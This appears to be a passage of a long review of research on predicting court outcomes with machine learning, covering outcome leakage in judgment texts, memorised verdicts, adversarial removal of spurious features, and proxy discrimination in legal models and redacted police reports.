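Medvedeva and colleagues trained three kinds of model on these early documents, and then trained the same three on the facts sections written at the end. The cases and labels were identical, and each test set came from the year after the training cases. The table gives the macro-F1 scores:

| Test year | Word counts, final text | Word counts, early text | H-BERT, final text | H-BERT, early text | LEGAL-BERT, final text | LEGAL-BERT, early text |
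|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 2018 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Medvedeva and McBride cite H-BERT's 2019 result, 0.92 on the final texts against 0.64 on the early ones. That gap is unusually wide, but in the three previous years it was 0.16 to 0.18, which is still large. The neural models also clearly outperformed word counts on the final texts, except in 2020, but did no better on the early ones, so their greater sophistication did not help with forecasting.

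In 2020 the gap disappeared because scores on the final texts fell sharply, while those on the early documents hardly changed. H-BERT missed 62% of the violations. The models may have relied on a drafting habit that the Court then dropped, but Medvedeva and colleagues found nothing unusual in the length, vocabulary or format of the 2020 cases, or in the mix of countries, and left the result unexplained.

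One objection is that the early documents contain less relevant information. They give only the applicant's side, while the final facts section also draws on the government's reply and the Court's own investigation. A lawyer would also forecast better from the fuller text, even if no phrases in it revealed the outcome. Medvedeva and colleagues accept this and note that models trained on the early documents did better on violations than on non-violations, as one would expect if the government's side was missing. However, part of that difference must come from the test sets, which contain more violations than non-violations, because this alone raises the F1 score for violations.

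They also checked whether the final texts helped only because they were longer, at about 2,000 words against 1,800. When they cut words from the middle of the final texts until the lengths matched, the word-count model's results changed little. They conclude that the ruling affects how the Court formulates the facts. The test rules out length as the explanation, but the shortened texts still contained information from both sides.

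The objection is harder to reconcile with LEGAL-BERT's result. The model read at most the first 512 word pieces of each text, no more than about a quarter of an average facts section, and still scored 0.90 in 2019. The opening paragraphs, as Medvedeva and colleagues themselves say, are generally about the applicant and the procedure, so they are unlikely to include, for example, the government's version of a beating.

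The type of document may instead have revealed the outcome. The "no violation" class includes applications that the Court rejected as inadmissible on the merits, without a full judgment. If those decisions follow a different template, a model could recognise them from the first lines, whereas the early documents all share one format. That would still be outcome leakage, but it would have little to do with how judges describe the facts. Specialists have since looked for other artefacts in the Strasbourg texts.

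In American courts, the filings of both sides are often available, so a model can be tested without using the judgment. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) used 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 civil cases. Its model made a new forecast at every filing, using only what was on record by then and nothing dated on or after the day of the final disposition. It chose between a win for the plaintiff, a loss and a settlement, and was right 61% of the time. Always answering "settlement" would have been right 45% of the time.

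Among cases of similar length, the forecasts did not become more certain as the file grew, as they should have if missing information were the main obstacle. This doesn't settle the question for Strasbourg, because some of what decides a lawsuit, such as how a witness comes across, may never reach the file. But it suggests that a one-sided summary is not the only reason genuine forecasts score so much lower. Some forecasts can still be useful when average accuracy is low. When Lera and colleagues' model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but it gave probabilities that high for only about one document in twenty.

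### Two hundred suspect phrases

For most courts, researchers can't obtain the earlier documents. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for leakage in the judgments themselves. They chose the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. One judgment often decides several claims, so they predicted each claim separately. Their 13,253 judgments contained 33,158 claims. Claimants won 39.5% of these and lost 48.8%, and 11.7% had some other result, such as a postponement.

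Instead of the judgments themselves, the models received a description of the claim, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts averaging about 80 word pieces. A language model had written both and was instructed to leave the outcome out of the summary. Any remaining leakage had therefore persisted despite this step.

DeepSeek, an open language model, extracted the outcomes of the 32,030 training claims from the judgments. For the 1,128 test claims, a human expert read the full judgments. Two law PhD students specialising in employment law then predicted the test outcomes from the same short texts the models had, and reached a macro-F1 of about 51 out of 100. The best trained models reached 62. DeepSeek, used as a predictor, scored 47 with instructions alone and 54 with five examples. These scores don't show that the trained models are better than employment lawyers,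 because the students were expected to spend only about a minute and a half on each claim, and a lawyer would never advise a client from a few sentences.

The two students also marked the claims whose text revealed the result, and at least one of them marked 289 of the 1,128, about a quarter. All but one of the standard trained models scored higher on these leaky claims than on the clean ones. The exception used only single words, so it couldn't detect a phrase such as "was unfairly dismissed". Leaky claims might also be easier to predict for some unrelated reason, so Watson and colleagues then changed the model's input.

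They used their best linear model, which relies on the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases. DeepSeek went through the list, without access to the model's weights, and picked out 200 phrases that might disclose the result. The model tended to give these phrases larger weights than the rest. The main results are:

| Version of the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested with all phrases | 62.27 |
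| Trained with only the 200 suspect phrases | 56.07 |
| Trained with all phrases, suspect ones masked in the test | 60.85 |
| Retrained without the suspect phrases | 61.62 |

The second row shows that the suspect phrases alone are enough to achieve most of the full model's score. If the test claims are distributed like the whole dataset, always answering "loss" would give a macro-F1 of about 22. On that assumption, a model using only the suspect phrases, which are 4% of the total, keeps about 85% of the full model's advantage over this baseline. It also scores higher than the two students.

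Yet the last row shows that the model does almost as well without the suspect phrases. Retraining without them lowered the score by 0.65 points, or about seven more wrong answers on a test of this size. Even masking them in the test alone, after the model had learned to use them, lowered it by only 1.42 points, or about 16 answers. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use shortcuts when these are available but can still extract "genuine legal signals" without them.

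The two results are compatible because the phrases and the rest of the text contain overlapping information about the outcome. However, the experiment does not fully support the second half of the conclusion. It shows that the remaining 4,800 phrases contain enough information to predict the outcome, but not that this information is legal. It may be more leakage. For example, the sentence "the claimant failed to prove her case" contains "the claimant failed", "claimant failed to" and "failed to prove". If only the second is on the list and the program removes only that feature, the other two still reveal the result.

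How much either figure means therefore depends on the list, which is not very reliable. A law professor and a law PhD candidate independently judged whether each of 30 phrases was leakage, and they agreed on 73%. DeepSeek's choices matched the PhD candidate's on 67% and the professor's on only 53%. Watson and colleagues reply that, for their experiments, the list must cover most of the strong cues but need not be precise. But poor coverage would make the retrained model seem less dependent on leakage than it is, and poor precision would exaggerate how much the model can do with leakage alone.

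The phrase "unauthorised deduction from", one of Watson and colleagues' own examples, shows the second problem. It has a large weight in favour of a win, and they treat it as revealing the outcome. But an unauthorised deduction from wages is a type of claim, which the worker names when starting the case. If such claims succeed more often than, say, discrimination claims, the phrase is a good basis for a forecast. "Claimant failed to" is ambiguous in another way. It could introduce the tribunal's finding that the claimant had not proved her case, or the employer's complaint that she had not come to work.

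Comparing claims of the same type would help to separate these possibilities. If "unauthorised deduction from" still predicted a win among claims about unpaid wages, that would suggest that tribunals use the phrase mainly when they agree with the worker. If it no longer predicted a win, the phrase was only identifying the type of claim.

### Outcomes a language model may already know

Removing phrases from the input does not help if the model was trained on text that reveals how the case ended. Training data for large language models can include published judgments, news reports and later cases that cite the decision. Watson and colleagues warn that a model may then be reproducing a result from this data when it appears to predict it. The test would be compromised even if the facts came from a document written years before the judgment.

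Raina and colleagues saw this in early experiments with Strasbourg cases, where models had memorised judgments, especially widely discussed ones. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) measured such knowledge of US cases with CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions on what a cited case decided. Given only the citation, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right answer from five options 74% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

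A model can have this knowledge without depending on it. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) introduced a way to check, using a language model to replace every case name and citation with an invented one while leaving the rest of the passage unchanged. *Commit or Abstain?* applied this check to newer systems. One of them, pplx-decider, could answer 71% of the questions from the citation alone, but its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 89.4% when the names and citations were replaced, so the surrounding passage was evidently enough for this task. Predicting who won is different, because the remembered fact is the answer itself. A model might also recognise a famous case from its facts, even with the names changed.

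The more reliable method is to test a model on cases decided after its training data ends. Ovcharov compared accuracy on decisions up to 2023 with accuracy on decisions from 2025 onwards. All nine models did slightly worse on the recent ones, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. If memory were responsible, the largest drops should occur in models whose training data could include the old decisions but not the new ones. Llama 3.3, whose data ends in December 2023, lost 2.4 points, and Llama 4 Maverick, whose data ends in August 2024, lost 2.1, but the largest drop was in Claude Sonnet 5, one of the most recent models. The results therefore show no sign of memorisation. However, they provide little evidence about whether models remember verdicts, because most of the tasks were to identify things like the type of court or the subject of the case, which a model can usually read in the document.

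Raina and colleagues did test verdicts, and chose Strasbourg judgments published from April 2025 onwards for this reason. But GPT-5.4's training data runs to 31 August 2025, so it could include about half of their 30 cases. They expect little memorisation, since few people had written about these judgments, and the model's weak results are consistent with that. They also note that a safe test on older cases requires an older model, whose results may not apply to current models.

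The US Supreme Court makes this easier because it hears new cases every year and decides most of them within months. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. All four models were released before the term began, so they can't have learned its decisions in training. They predicted some aspects of the decisions with surprising accuracy, but the study found that conventional measures overstated their performance.

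Medvedeva and McBride recommend collecting predictions while cases are still pending, then waiting for the court to rule. This excludes phrases that leak the outcome and verdicts memorized in training, provided that the input also comes from documents available at the time. In Strasbourg the wait can last years, and by then the model will be out of date.

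## Can experts find irrelevant signals and train them out?

A quicker approach is to keep the published judgments and have a specialist look for suspect signals in them, as Santosh and colleagues did. Oana Ichim, a member of the team and an expert on the European Court of Human Rights, picked out features of the text that predicted the outcome but had no legal bearing on it. The team trained a model to ignore these features, using the cases that Chalkidis and colleagues published in 2019 and a newer collection that records the outcome for each article of the Convention.

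### Inadmissible cases with the wrong label

The 2019 collection has 7,100 training cases, 3,551 labelled "violation" and 3,549 labelled "non-violation". Santosh and colleagues found that 2,608 of the "non-violation" cases were inadmissible. The Court declares an application inadmissible when, for example, the applicant has missed the time limit or has not first gone through the national courts, and it then doesn't examine whether the state violated the Convention. Namazov and colleagues later checked the same labels and found only 652 cases in which the Court had examined the complaint and found no violation. Nearly all the rest were inadmissible, and some were violations that the original keyword search had missed.

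The wrong labels matter because the Court's two kinds of decision follow different templates. A full judgment gives the applicant's nationality and lawyer in a section called "Procedure", which the dataset leaves out. An inadmissibility decision usually gives them in the first sentence of the facts, which the dataset includes. The paragraph numbers also differ, because the numbering in a full judgment continues from the procedure section.

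| Training cases | Violation | Non-violation |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sentences | 55 | 35 |
| Average first paragraph number | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Share containing the word "represented" | 17% | 68% |

A program that answers "non-violation" whenever it finds the word "represented", and "violation" otherwise, would be right in 83% of the violation cases and 68% of the non-violation cases, or about 75% of the whole training set. The neural models also relied on the word. When Santosh and colleagues inserted "represented" into the facts of violation cases, the models' predictions flipped.

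Paragraph numbers had an even larger effect. When they were removed from the test cases, the macro-F1 of a model trained in the ordinary way fell from 81.23 to 51.16. Random guessing scored 49.1 in Chalkidis and colleagues' experiments. The model may have done worse partly because it had never seen a text without numbers, but a lawyer would hardly notice their absence.

A model trained without the numbers from the start scored 82.67, so a high score didn't require them. The model could still use "represented" and the length of the text, just as the model that Watson and colleagues retrained without the suspect phrases could still use other signals.

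The templates make an earlier result less reassuring. Chalkidis and colleagues had replaced every name in the texts with a general tag, so that "Kharkiv" became "LOCATION", and retrained their models. HIER-BERT's macro-F1 fell from 82.0 to 80.1, and the score of the network that had given "Kharkiv" a high weight fell only from 80.5 to 80.2. But masking names leaves in the word "represented", so a model could keep its score without learning any more law. The templates also support the suspicion that LEGAL-BERT scored so well on the final texts by recognising the type of document.

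### Finding the suspect words

Santosh and colleagues deleted the paragraph numbers. To find suspect words, they trained a decision tree, which classifies a case through a series of yes-or-no questions about the words in its text. They limited each tree to three questions per case so that it could use only the most informative words. They then removed those words from the data, trained another tree on what was left, and repeated the process. Even the first tree, which used only single words, was almost as accurate as the BERT models.

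Some words appear in a tree by accident, because they occur in a handful of cases that happen to have the same outcome. To filter these out, Santosh and colleagues used local mutual information (LMI), which for a word t and a label y is

LMI(t, y) = p(t, y) × log( p(t | y) / p(t) )

The logarithm is large when the word is much more common under that label than overall. The first factor, the joint frequency of word and label, makes the result small for rare words.

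In a simplified example, the probabilities are shares of the training cases. "Represented" occurs in 68% of non-violation cases and 42.5% of all cases, so the logarithm of their ratio is 0.47. It occurs together with the non-violation label in 34% of all cases, so its LMI is 0.34 × 0.47 = 0.16. A surname that occurred in ten cases, all of them non-violations, would have a higher logarithm, 0.69, but its joint frequency would be only 0.0014. Its LMI would therefore be about 0.001, and the filter would drop it while keeping "represented".

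Ichim then sorted the remaining words into legally relevant and spurious ones. For the violation task, the spurious words were "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". Most fit the standard opening, in which an applicant is, say, a Ukrainian national represented by Mr X, a lawyer practising in Kharkiv. Sorting a short list takes an expert far less time than marking the relevant passages in thousands of judgments.

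The team added two features that no single word expresses: the length of the text and the respondent state, which is the government the complaint is against. Applicants bring certain complaints mostly against a few states, so the state's identity correlates with the outcome. But a judge is not allowed to base a finding of a violation on which government is accused.

Bhambhoria, Dahan and Zhu (2021) examined this problem earlier in *Investigating the State-of-the-Art Performance and Explainability of Legal Judgment Prediction*. They attributed the gains of Longformer, a neural model for long texts, to spurious correlations, and reported that XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, did about as well without this problem. But the Strasbourg trees suggest that simple models can pick up the same signals. The advantage of a small tree is that an expert can see which words it uses.

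### Training with an opponent

The model has two parts. A feature extractor F turns the text x into a list of numbers, and a classifier C predicts the outcome from them. Santosh and colleagues added discriminators, small networks that try to work out an unwanted feature from the same numbers. One guesses the respondent state, one the approximate length, and one which of the spurious words the text contains. Training adjusts each discriminator D_k to reduce its own error. It adjusts the extractor and the classifier to minimise

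L(C(F(x)), y_c) − Σ λ_k L(D_k(F(x)), y_k)

Here L measures the error, y_c is the true outcome, y_k is the true value of the unwanted feature, and λ_k sets how much that feature counts. Because of the minus sign, larger discriminator errors lower the extractor's overall loss.

In an invented example with one discriminator and λ = 0.1, one encoding of the texts gives an outcome error of 0.40 and a discriminator error of 0.30, so the total is 0.40 − (0.1 × 0.30) = 0.37. A second encoding gives errors of 0.45 and 1.50, so the total is 0.45 − (0.1 × 1.50) = 0.30. The second total is lower because that encoding hides the respondent state better, so training selects it even though it predicts outcomes slightly less well.

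A gradient reversal layer lets the program train all the parts together. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The layer sits between the extractor and the discriminators. It passes the extractor's numbers forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients by −λ on their way back. The error signal that trains a discriminator to identify the state therefore also trains the extractor to remove information about the state.

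### Agreement with the expert's paragraphs

To see whether the model now relied on better parts of the text, the team used integrated gradients, a technique that estimates how much each paragraph contributed to the prediction. They then compared the most influential paragraphs with those an expert had marked. Ichim marked 50 cases from the older collection, and for the newer one the team used 50 cases marked for a previous study.

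The measure is precision@Oracle. If the expert marked eight paragraphs in a case, it takes the model's top eight and counts the share that the expert also marked. The name refers to the cut-off, which comes from the expert's own answer. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Task | Random choice | Ordinary model | Without paragraph numbers | All signals trained out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation, development cases | 38.7 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 44.4 |
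| Any violation, test cases | 28.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Articles alleged | 36.7 | 39.1 | 41.5 | 44.8 |
| Articles violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 46.0 |
| Articles violated, given the allegations | 36.7 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 44.9 |

On the older collection's test cases, the ordinary model predicted outcomes with a macro-F1 of 81, but its choice of paragraphs matched the expert's barely more often than a random choice would. The full method improved agreement in every row of the results table, but the expert had marked fewer than half of the paragraphs it ranked highest.

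The samples were small, and each average has a standard error of about three to four points. Santosh and colleagues compared the last two columns on the same cases, which is a more sensitive test, and found p-values between 0.008 and 0.164. Three of the five were below the usual threshold of 0.05, but only the one for articles violated would remain significant after a standard correction for five comparisons. The differences all go in the same direction, which is some further support, though the last three rows are not independent because they use the same 50 cases.

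Training the signals out hardly changed how well the model predicted outcomes. Compared with the ordinary model, macro-F1 rose from 81.2 to 81.5 for any violation, but fell from 68.4 to 66.8 for the articles alleged and from 58.8 to 58.1 for the articles violated. When the model was given the allegations, macro-F1 for the articles violated rose from 68.2 to 69.3.

The expert also saw highlighted texts from 40 cases, in random order, and rated the words that two of the models relied on from −2 to 2. Her average rating for whether the model relied on enough of the text rose from 0.15 with only the paragraph numbers removed to 0.55 with all signals trained out. Her average rating for how well it avoided irrelevant words rose from 0.475 to 0.625. Since she had chosen the words to train out, a model that avoids them should look better to her. Agreement also improved on the 50 cases from the previous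 study, which are a more independent check.

### Which words are irrelevant?

Ichim counted a word as legally relevant if it could enter into legal reasoning on its own. She rejected "religious" by this test for the task in which the model is given the allegations. Article 9 protects freedom of religion, but Ichim thought the Court decides such cases by criteria such as tolerance and pluralism. Religion also comes up under other articles, so the word indicates the subject of a case, not whether the state did anything wrong.

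That is reasonable for a model that already knows the applicant has invoked Article 9. Another lawyer could reply that the dispute may be about whether a practice is religious at all. "Investigation", on the same list, is harder to reject because Article 3 includes a duty to investigate, and many torture cases depend on what the investigators did. For two other tasks, Ichim's list includes "detained", although detention is the main subject of Article 5.

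Her defence would be that the word "investigation" alone doesn't show whether there was an investigation or whether it was any good. But the discriminator penalises any trace of the word in the numbers that represent the whole text, which could also make it harder for the model to use "the prosecutor refused to open an investigation". Judging each word on its own is therefore too strict a test for deciding what to train out. A second expert might also have chosen differently, since the two lawyers who checked Watson and colleagues' list of phrases often disagreed.

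### Signals that survive

The method can remove only what the trees and the expert find, and other words may carry the same information. When the task was to identify the articles alleged, removing the most informative words round after round barely lowered the trees' accuracy, because they could always use other words about police misconduct or court proceedings. In the violation task, accuracy fell steeply, but only after the fifth round.

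A list of single words also can't capture how the Court selects facts. Ichim gives the example of positive obligations, which are duties to take steps to protect a right. The Court may stress the national authorities' failures when it finds that a state has breached such a duty, and their efforts to bring the law into line with the Convention when it finds no violation. These facts are legally relevant, so an expert would have no reason to reject the words that describe them, but the Court's choice of which to stress reveals the outcome.

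Even for the signals on the list, a discriminator's failure shows only that one small network could not recover the information; a different network might still recover it. Santosh and colleagues suspect that their final model still relies on other spurious features, which they expect to be increasingly hard to recognise, even for experts.

In *FairLex*, Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial training on the respondent state more directly. They wanted a model to be equally accurate for complaints against central and eastern European states, which made up 80% of the training cases, and for complaints against all other states. With ordinary training, macro-F1 differed by about 17 points between the two groups. Adversarial training reduced the gap to about 12 points. Putting equal numbers of cases from both groups in each training batch reduced it to 11 points alone. The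 adversarial version already included this step, so its discriminator did not reduce the gap any further.

Equal accuracy is a different aim from ignoring the state, so the result doesn't contradict the improved agreement with experts. But it suggests that this kind of training can do harm as well as good. When the same researchers trained a topic classifier for US Supreme Court opinions to conceal whether a decision was liberal or conservative, its macro-F1 fell from 78 to 41. A signal can be so closely tied to the subject of a case that training a model to remove the signal also makes it worse at identifying the subject.

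### Violation rates by article

A model with no suspect words to rely on can still do well by learning how often the Court finds a violation of each article. In the newer collection, which contains only admissible cases, the rates in the 9,000 training cases were:

| Article | Share of cases alleging it | Violation found when alleged |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (fair trial) | 60% | 85% |
| 3 (torture and ill-treatment) | 19% | 75% |
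| 5 (liberty) | 18% | 81% |
| 1 of Protocol 1 (property) | 17% | 87% |
| 8 (private and family life) | 12% | 65% |
| 2 (life) | 7% | 79% |
| 14 (discrimination) | 5% | 31% |
| 10 (expression) | 5% | 63% |
| 11 (assembly) | 2% | 67% |
| 9 (religion) | 1% | 49% |

When an applicant alleges a violation of Article 6, a model will be right about 85% of the time if it recognises complaints about slow or unfair proceedings and always predicts a violation. It can do this by identifying the topic of the case, without assessing whether the complaint is justified.

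This matters most in the task where the model is given the allegations. Based on the rates above and the few violations the Court found without an allegation, a rule that declares every alleged violation proven would have a macro-F1 of about 79 and a micro-F1 of about 87 on the training cases. Micro-F1 pools the answers for all articles before computing the score. With all signals trained out, Santosh and colleagues' model had a macro-F1 of 69 and a micro-F1 of 79 on the test cases.

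The comparison is inexact because the test cases are more recent and the Court rejected somewhat more claims in them, but the difference is probably modest. In the counts from *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, by Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022), 26% of training cases with an allegation included at least one that failed, compared with 29% of test cases. A micro-F1 of 79 is therefore no evidence that the model weighed the facts. Santosh and colleagues recommend publishing such rates beside a model's scores, along with the results of simple classifiers that can exploit known distractors.

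Valvoda and colleagues asked models to identify the claims that the Court rejected. In the usual version of the task, the label 0 can mean either that the Court rejected a claim or that nobody made it, so a model never has to tell the two apart. Standard models had an F1 of about 75 for violations but at best 10 for rejected claims, slightly below the 11 that random guessing achieved. The rarity of rejected claims can't fully explain this result, although rare outcomes do tend to have lower F1 scores. Under Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, the training data contained more rejected claims than successful ones, yet the standard models correctly identified none of the rejected claims.

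They suggest that successful claims tend to resemble earlier successful ones, whereas claims often fail because the judge finds a decisive difference from precedent. In *Wetjen and Others v. Germany*, the state had placed children in foster care because their religious parents caned them. The parents invoked the right to family life and lost. An earlier case about a religious father and alleged domestic violence looks similar, but there the court found a violation. A lawyer would see that in *Wetjen* the state had stepped in to protect the children.

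Valvoda and colleagues' best model for rejected claims first estimates whether a lawyer would invoke the article, then whether the claim would succeed. It raised the F1 for rejected claims to 24 and predicted *Wetjen* correctly. The model relies on claims and violations both being easy to predict, and treats the remainder as rejections. Valvoda and colleagues don't attribute the gain to any knowledge of the law.

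Gradient reversal could also make it harder for a model to rely on an article's violation rate. Santosh, Ichim and Grabmair (2023), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Article-aware Legal Outcome Classification*, gave a model the facts together with the text of one article. They trained a discriminator to identify the article from the model's internal numbers, and trained the model to make this difficult. They wanted the model to compare the facts with the article's wording, so that it could handle articles whose outcomes it had never seen. It did better on those articles than a model without this training, though the task remained hard.

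### Newer ways to correct a model

Later work on the Strasbourg data has mostly confirmed the problem but hasn't repeated the remedy. Namazov and colleagues removed the inadmissible cases and rebuilt the dataset, instead of training a model to ignore the template. On equal numbers of violations and genuine non-violations, LEGAL-BERT had an F1 of 0.77. A model can therefore score fairly well without the template, although the facts still come from finished judgments. When researchers know a label is wrong, correcting it is simpler than adversarial training and doesn't depend on an expert's list of words.

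*UNMASK* (2026) automates the search for unknown signals. It looks for candidate shortcuts in a text classifier, checks their effect using altered texts written by language models, and trains the classifier to avoid them. Its reported experiments cover online comments and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In legal texts, someone would still have to decide whether a word such as "investigation" is a shortcut or part of the legal test.

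Other researchers correct the verdicts directly. Jeong and Lee leave the model unchanged and add a second agent that acts as a defence lawyer, challenging the assumption of guilt at each stage of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues point out that a lower rate of false convictions may only mean that a system has become more likely to acquit everyone, so they use their paired Chinese cases to check that the guilty verdict in one version of a case stands when the verdict in the other changes.

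Before designing their editing method, they examined how Qwen3-8B represents the two versions. They took pairs the model had judged correctly, subtracted its internal numbers for the guilty version from those for the innocent one, and averaged the differences. Adding a shift based on these differences could reverse the verdict in about 71% to 83% of the cases the model had wrongly judged guilty, depending on the type of legal condition. So the model often had the information needed for the right answer.

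The same shift also weakened the correct guilty verdict in the matching case. Wang and colleagues then removed the part of the shift to which correct guilty verdicts were most sensitive. This reduced the damage in every comparison, but most of the damage remained.

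## When is a predictive feature unlawful, and does deleting it help?

Every correction described so far requires someone to first decide which features a model may use, as Ichim did with the respondent state. For many other features, that decision depends on the legal question, and the law forbids using some of them no matter how well they predict.

### Irrelevant, forbidden or required

The number of a judgment's first paragraph has no bearing on whether police officers beat someone. No law forbids judges to consider it, because no judge would want to. Race is different because people do treat it as informative. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the US Supreme Court reviewed a death sentence from Texas. The jury had to decide whether Duane Buck was likely to be violent in future, and a psychologist had testified that being Black made this statistically more likely. The Court ruled for Buck on the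 principle that the law punishes people for what they do, not who they are, which would apply even if the statistic were accurate.

Other features must not be used to decide one question but are necessary to decide another. A thief's nationality is no reason for a longer prison term. But Protocol 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights forbids a state from expelling its own nationals, so a court can't decide an expulsion case without knowing the person's nationality.

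Legal experts had to draw such lines for *LLMs on Trial*, which tested how language models sentence defendants in Chinese cases. They excluded defendants under 18 or over 75 from the test on age, because Chinese criminal law treats them differently. They excluded "duty crimes", which state officials commit in the course of their work, from the test on occupation. For example, an official who takes a bribe commits a duty crime, which is a separate offence from taking a bribe outside the state sector.

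A program that deleted every mention of age, nationality and occupation would therefore remove facts that decide some cases. Models already make errors on the bribery distinction even when the text includes the relevant facts. *LJPCHECK* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested five models trained on Chinese cases. The most accurate, Rformer, named the wrong charge in 39% of short bribery cases, and it tended to choose the offence for people who don't work for the state.

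### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. *FairLex* (Chalkidis et al.) lists the characteristics that EU law protects: sex, racial or ethnic origin, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, and age. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

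The European Court of Human Rights applied this idea to schools in *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007). Czech authorities used tests of intellectual ability to decide which children went to special schools. The tests did not refer to ethnicity, but the authorities sent Roma children to these schools far more often than other children. The Court found discrimination without proof that anyone had intended it.

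Proving discrimination under the US Constitution requires more than a statistical disparity. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court considered statistics showing that courts in Georgia imposed the death penalty far more often when the victim was white. But it upheld Warren McCleskey's death sentence because the statistics did not prove that anyone had acted with a discriminatory purpose in his case.

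A model that takes race as an input and predicts harsher outcomes for one group resembles direct discrimination. Deleting race removes that problem, but the model may then rely on a proxy, such as the district where a defendant lives, and still disadvantage the same group. Its developer could argue that using the district improves accuracy, which is a legitimate aim. This defence is weak if the district improves accuracy only because past courts treated the group more harshly.

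### What a proxy keeps

Suppose, with invented figures, that courts try equal numbers of Greens and Blues on identical facts but jail 60% of the Greens and 40% of the Blues. The city has two districts, and 90% of the Greens live in the North and 90% of the Blues in the South. A developer deletes group membership from the data and trains a model on the district alone.

In the North, nine defendants in ten are Green, so the courts jailed 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% of defendants there. In the South they jailed 42%. The model learns these two figures, and its average prediction for each group is:

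Greens: 0.9 × 58% + 0.1 × 42% = 56.4%

Blues: 0.1 × 58% + 0.9 × 42% = 43.6%

Of the 20-point gap, 12.8 points remain. In general, if a share *a* of each group lives in its own district, the model keeps (2*a* − 1)² of the gap, which is 64% when *a* is 0.9 and 16% when *a* is 0.7. But legal texts usually contain several proxies. If surnames also matched the group 90% of the time, independently of district, a model using both would keep 15.6 points.

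Deleting the feature also shifts some of the disadvantage to other people. A Blue defendant from the North had a 40% chance of being jailed by the courts, but the model now predicts 58% because of who else lives there.

Many legal judgment models output a label instead of a probability, which widens the gap between Greens and Blues. A model that outputs "jail" whenever the probability exceeds 50% would predict jail for everyone from the North and nobody from the South. It would therefore predict jail for 90% of Greens and 10% of Blues, even though it never had the group as an input. This gap of 80 points is four times the one in the courts' decisions.

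### Hiding race from prosecutors

California has tried deletion on a large scale. A 2022 law requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police report with race, names and skin colour blacked out. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, their own program for redacting these reports, which prosecutors used on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The program also removes places, hairstyles, and hair and eye colour, which the law does not require.

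The program left a name, a mention of race or a physical description in only 3.3% of the reports tested. To estimate whether a reader could still work out the arrested person's race after redaction, Walia and colleagues took 1,445 reports from 36 states, each about a single arrested person whose race the report recorded. A language model scored how strongly each kind of clue, such as names, places, clothing or ways of speaking, pointed to a non-White person. A simple classifier then predicted race from these scores, leaving out some kinds of clue to imitate redaction.

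Each result is an AUC score, which here is the probability that the classifier ranks a report about a non-White person above one about a White person from the same county, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Clues available to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| All clues | 0.821 |
| Clues left after the redaction California requires | 0.702 |
| Clues left after bc2's wider redaction | 0.627 |
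| Only the alleged offence, the county's population and basic features of the report | 0.529 |

The last row serves as the baseline because a prosecutor has to know the information in it. Above that baseline, the required redaction leaves 59% of the racial signal, and the wider redaction leaves 34%. These shares are rough, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two redactions overlap slightly. The test also assumes that each redaction removes everything it targets, and an experienced prosecutor may be better or worse than a language model at guessing race from what is left.

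Some of the remaining clues belong in the report. Walia and colleagues would keep a victim's statement in African American Vernacular English as it is, because a prosecutor should decide on unaltered facts. But a language model may not process such a statement neutrally. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on the same sentence in that dialect and in standard American English. All 19 rated the dialect version as angrier and less professional. The models were labelling text, not deciding cases, but a model that rates a witness as angrier may also assess the evidence differently.

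### Equal accuracy

FairLex defines fairness as equal accuracy across groups, and equal accuracy was also the aim of its experiment on respondent states. Chalkidis and colleagues also compared accuracy across groups defined by sex, age, region, language, area of law and other attributes, using cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the US Supreme Court, Switzerland and China.

A model can meet this definition and still treat Greens and Blues in opposite ways. If it assigns jail to every Green and no Blue, it is right 60% of the time for each group. Equal accuracy still matters to people who rely on forecasts, because a tool that works badly for one group gives its members bad advice.

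In FairLex, the group with the fewest training cases had the worst score for only four of the ten attributes, so collecting more cases from small groups would not be a general remedy. On Chinese cases, macro-F1 was almost the same for male and female defendants (60.3 and 60.1), although only 8% of the training cases had female defendants. Macro-F1 differed more by region, from 66.8 in Beijing to 56.4 in Sichuan. On Strasbourg cases, the model scored 6.2 points higher on women's applications than on men's according to the results table, though the paper's text gives 16.2.

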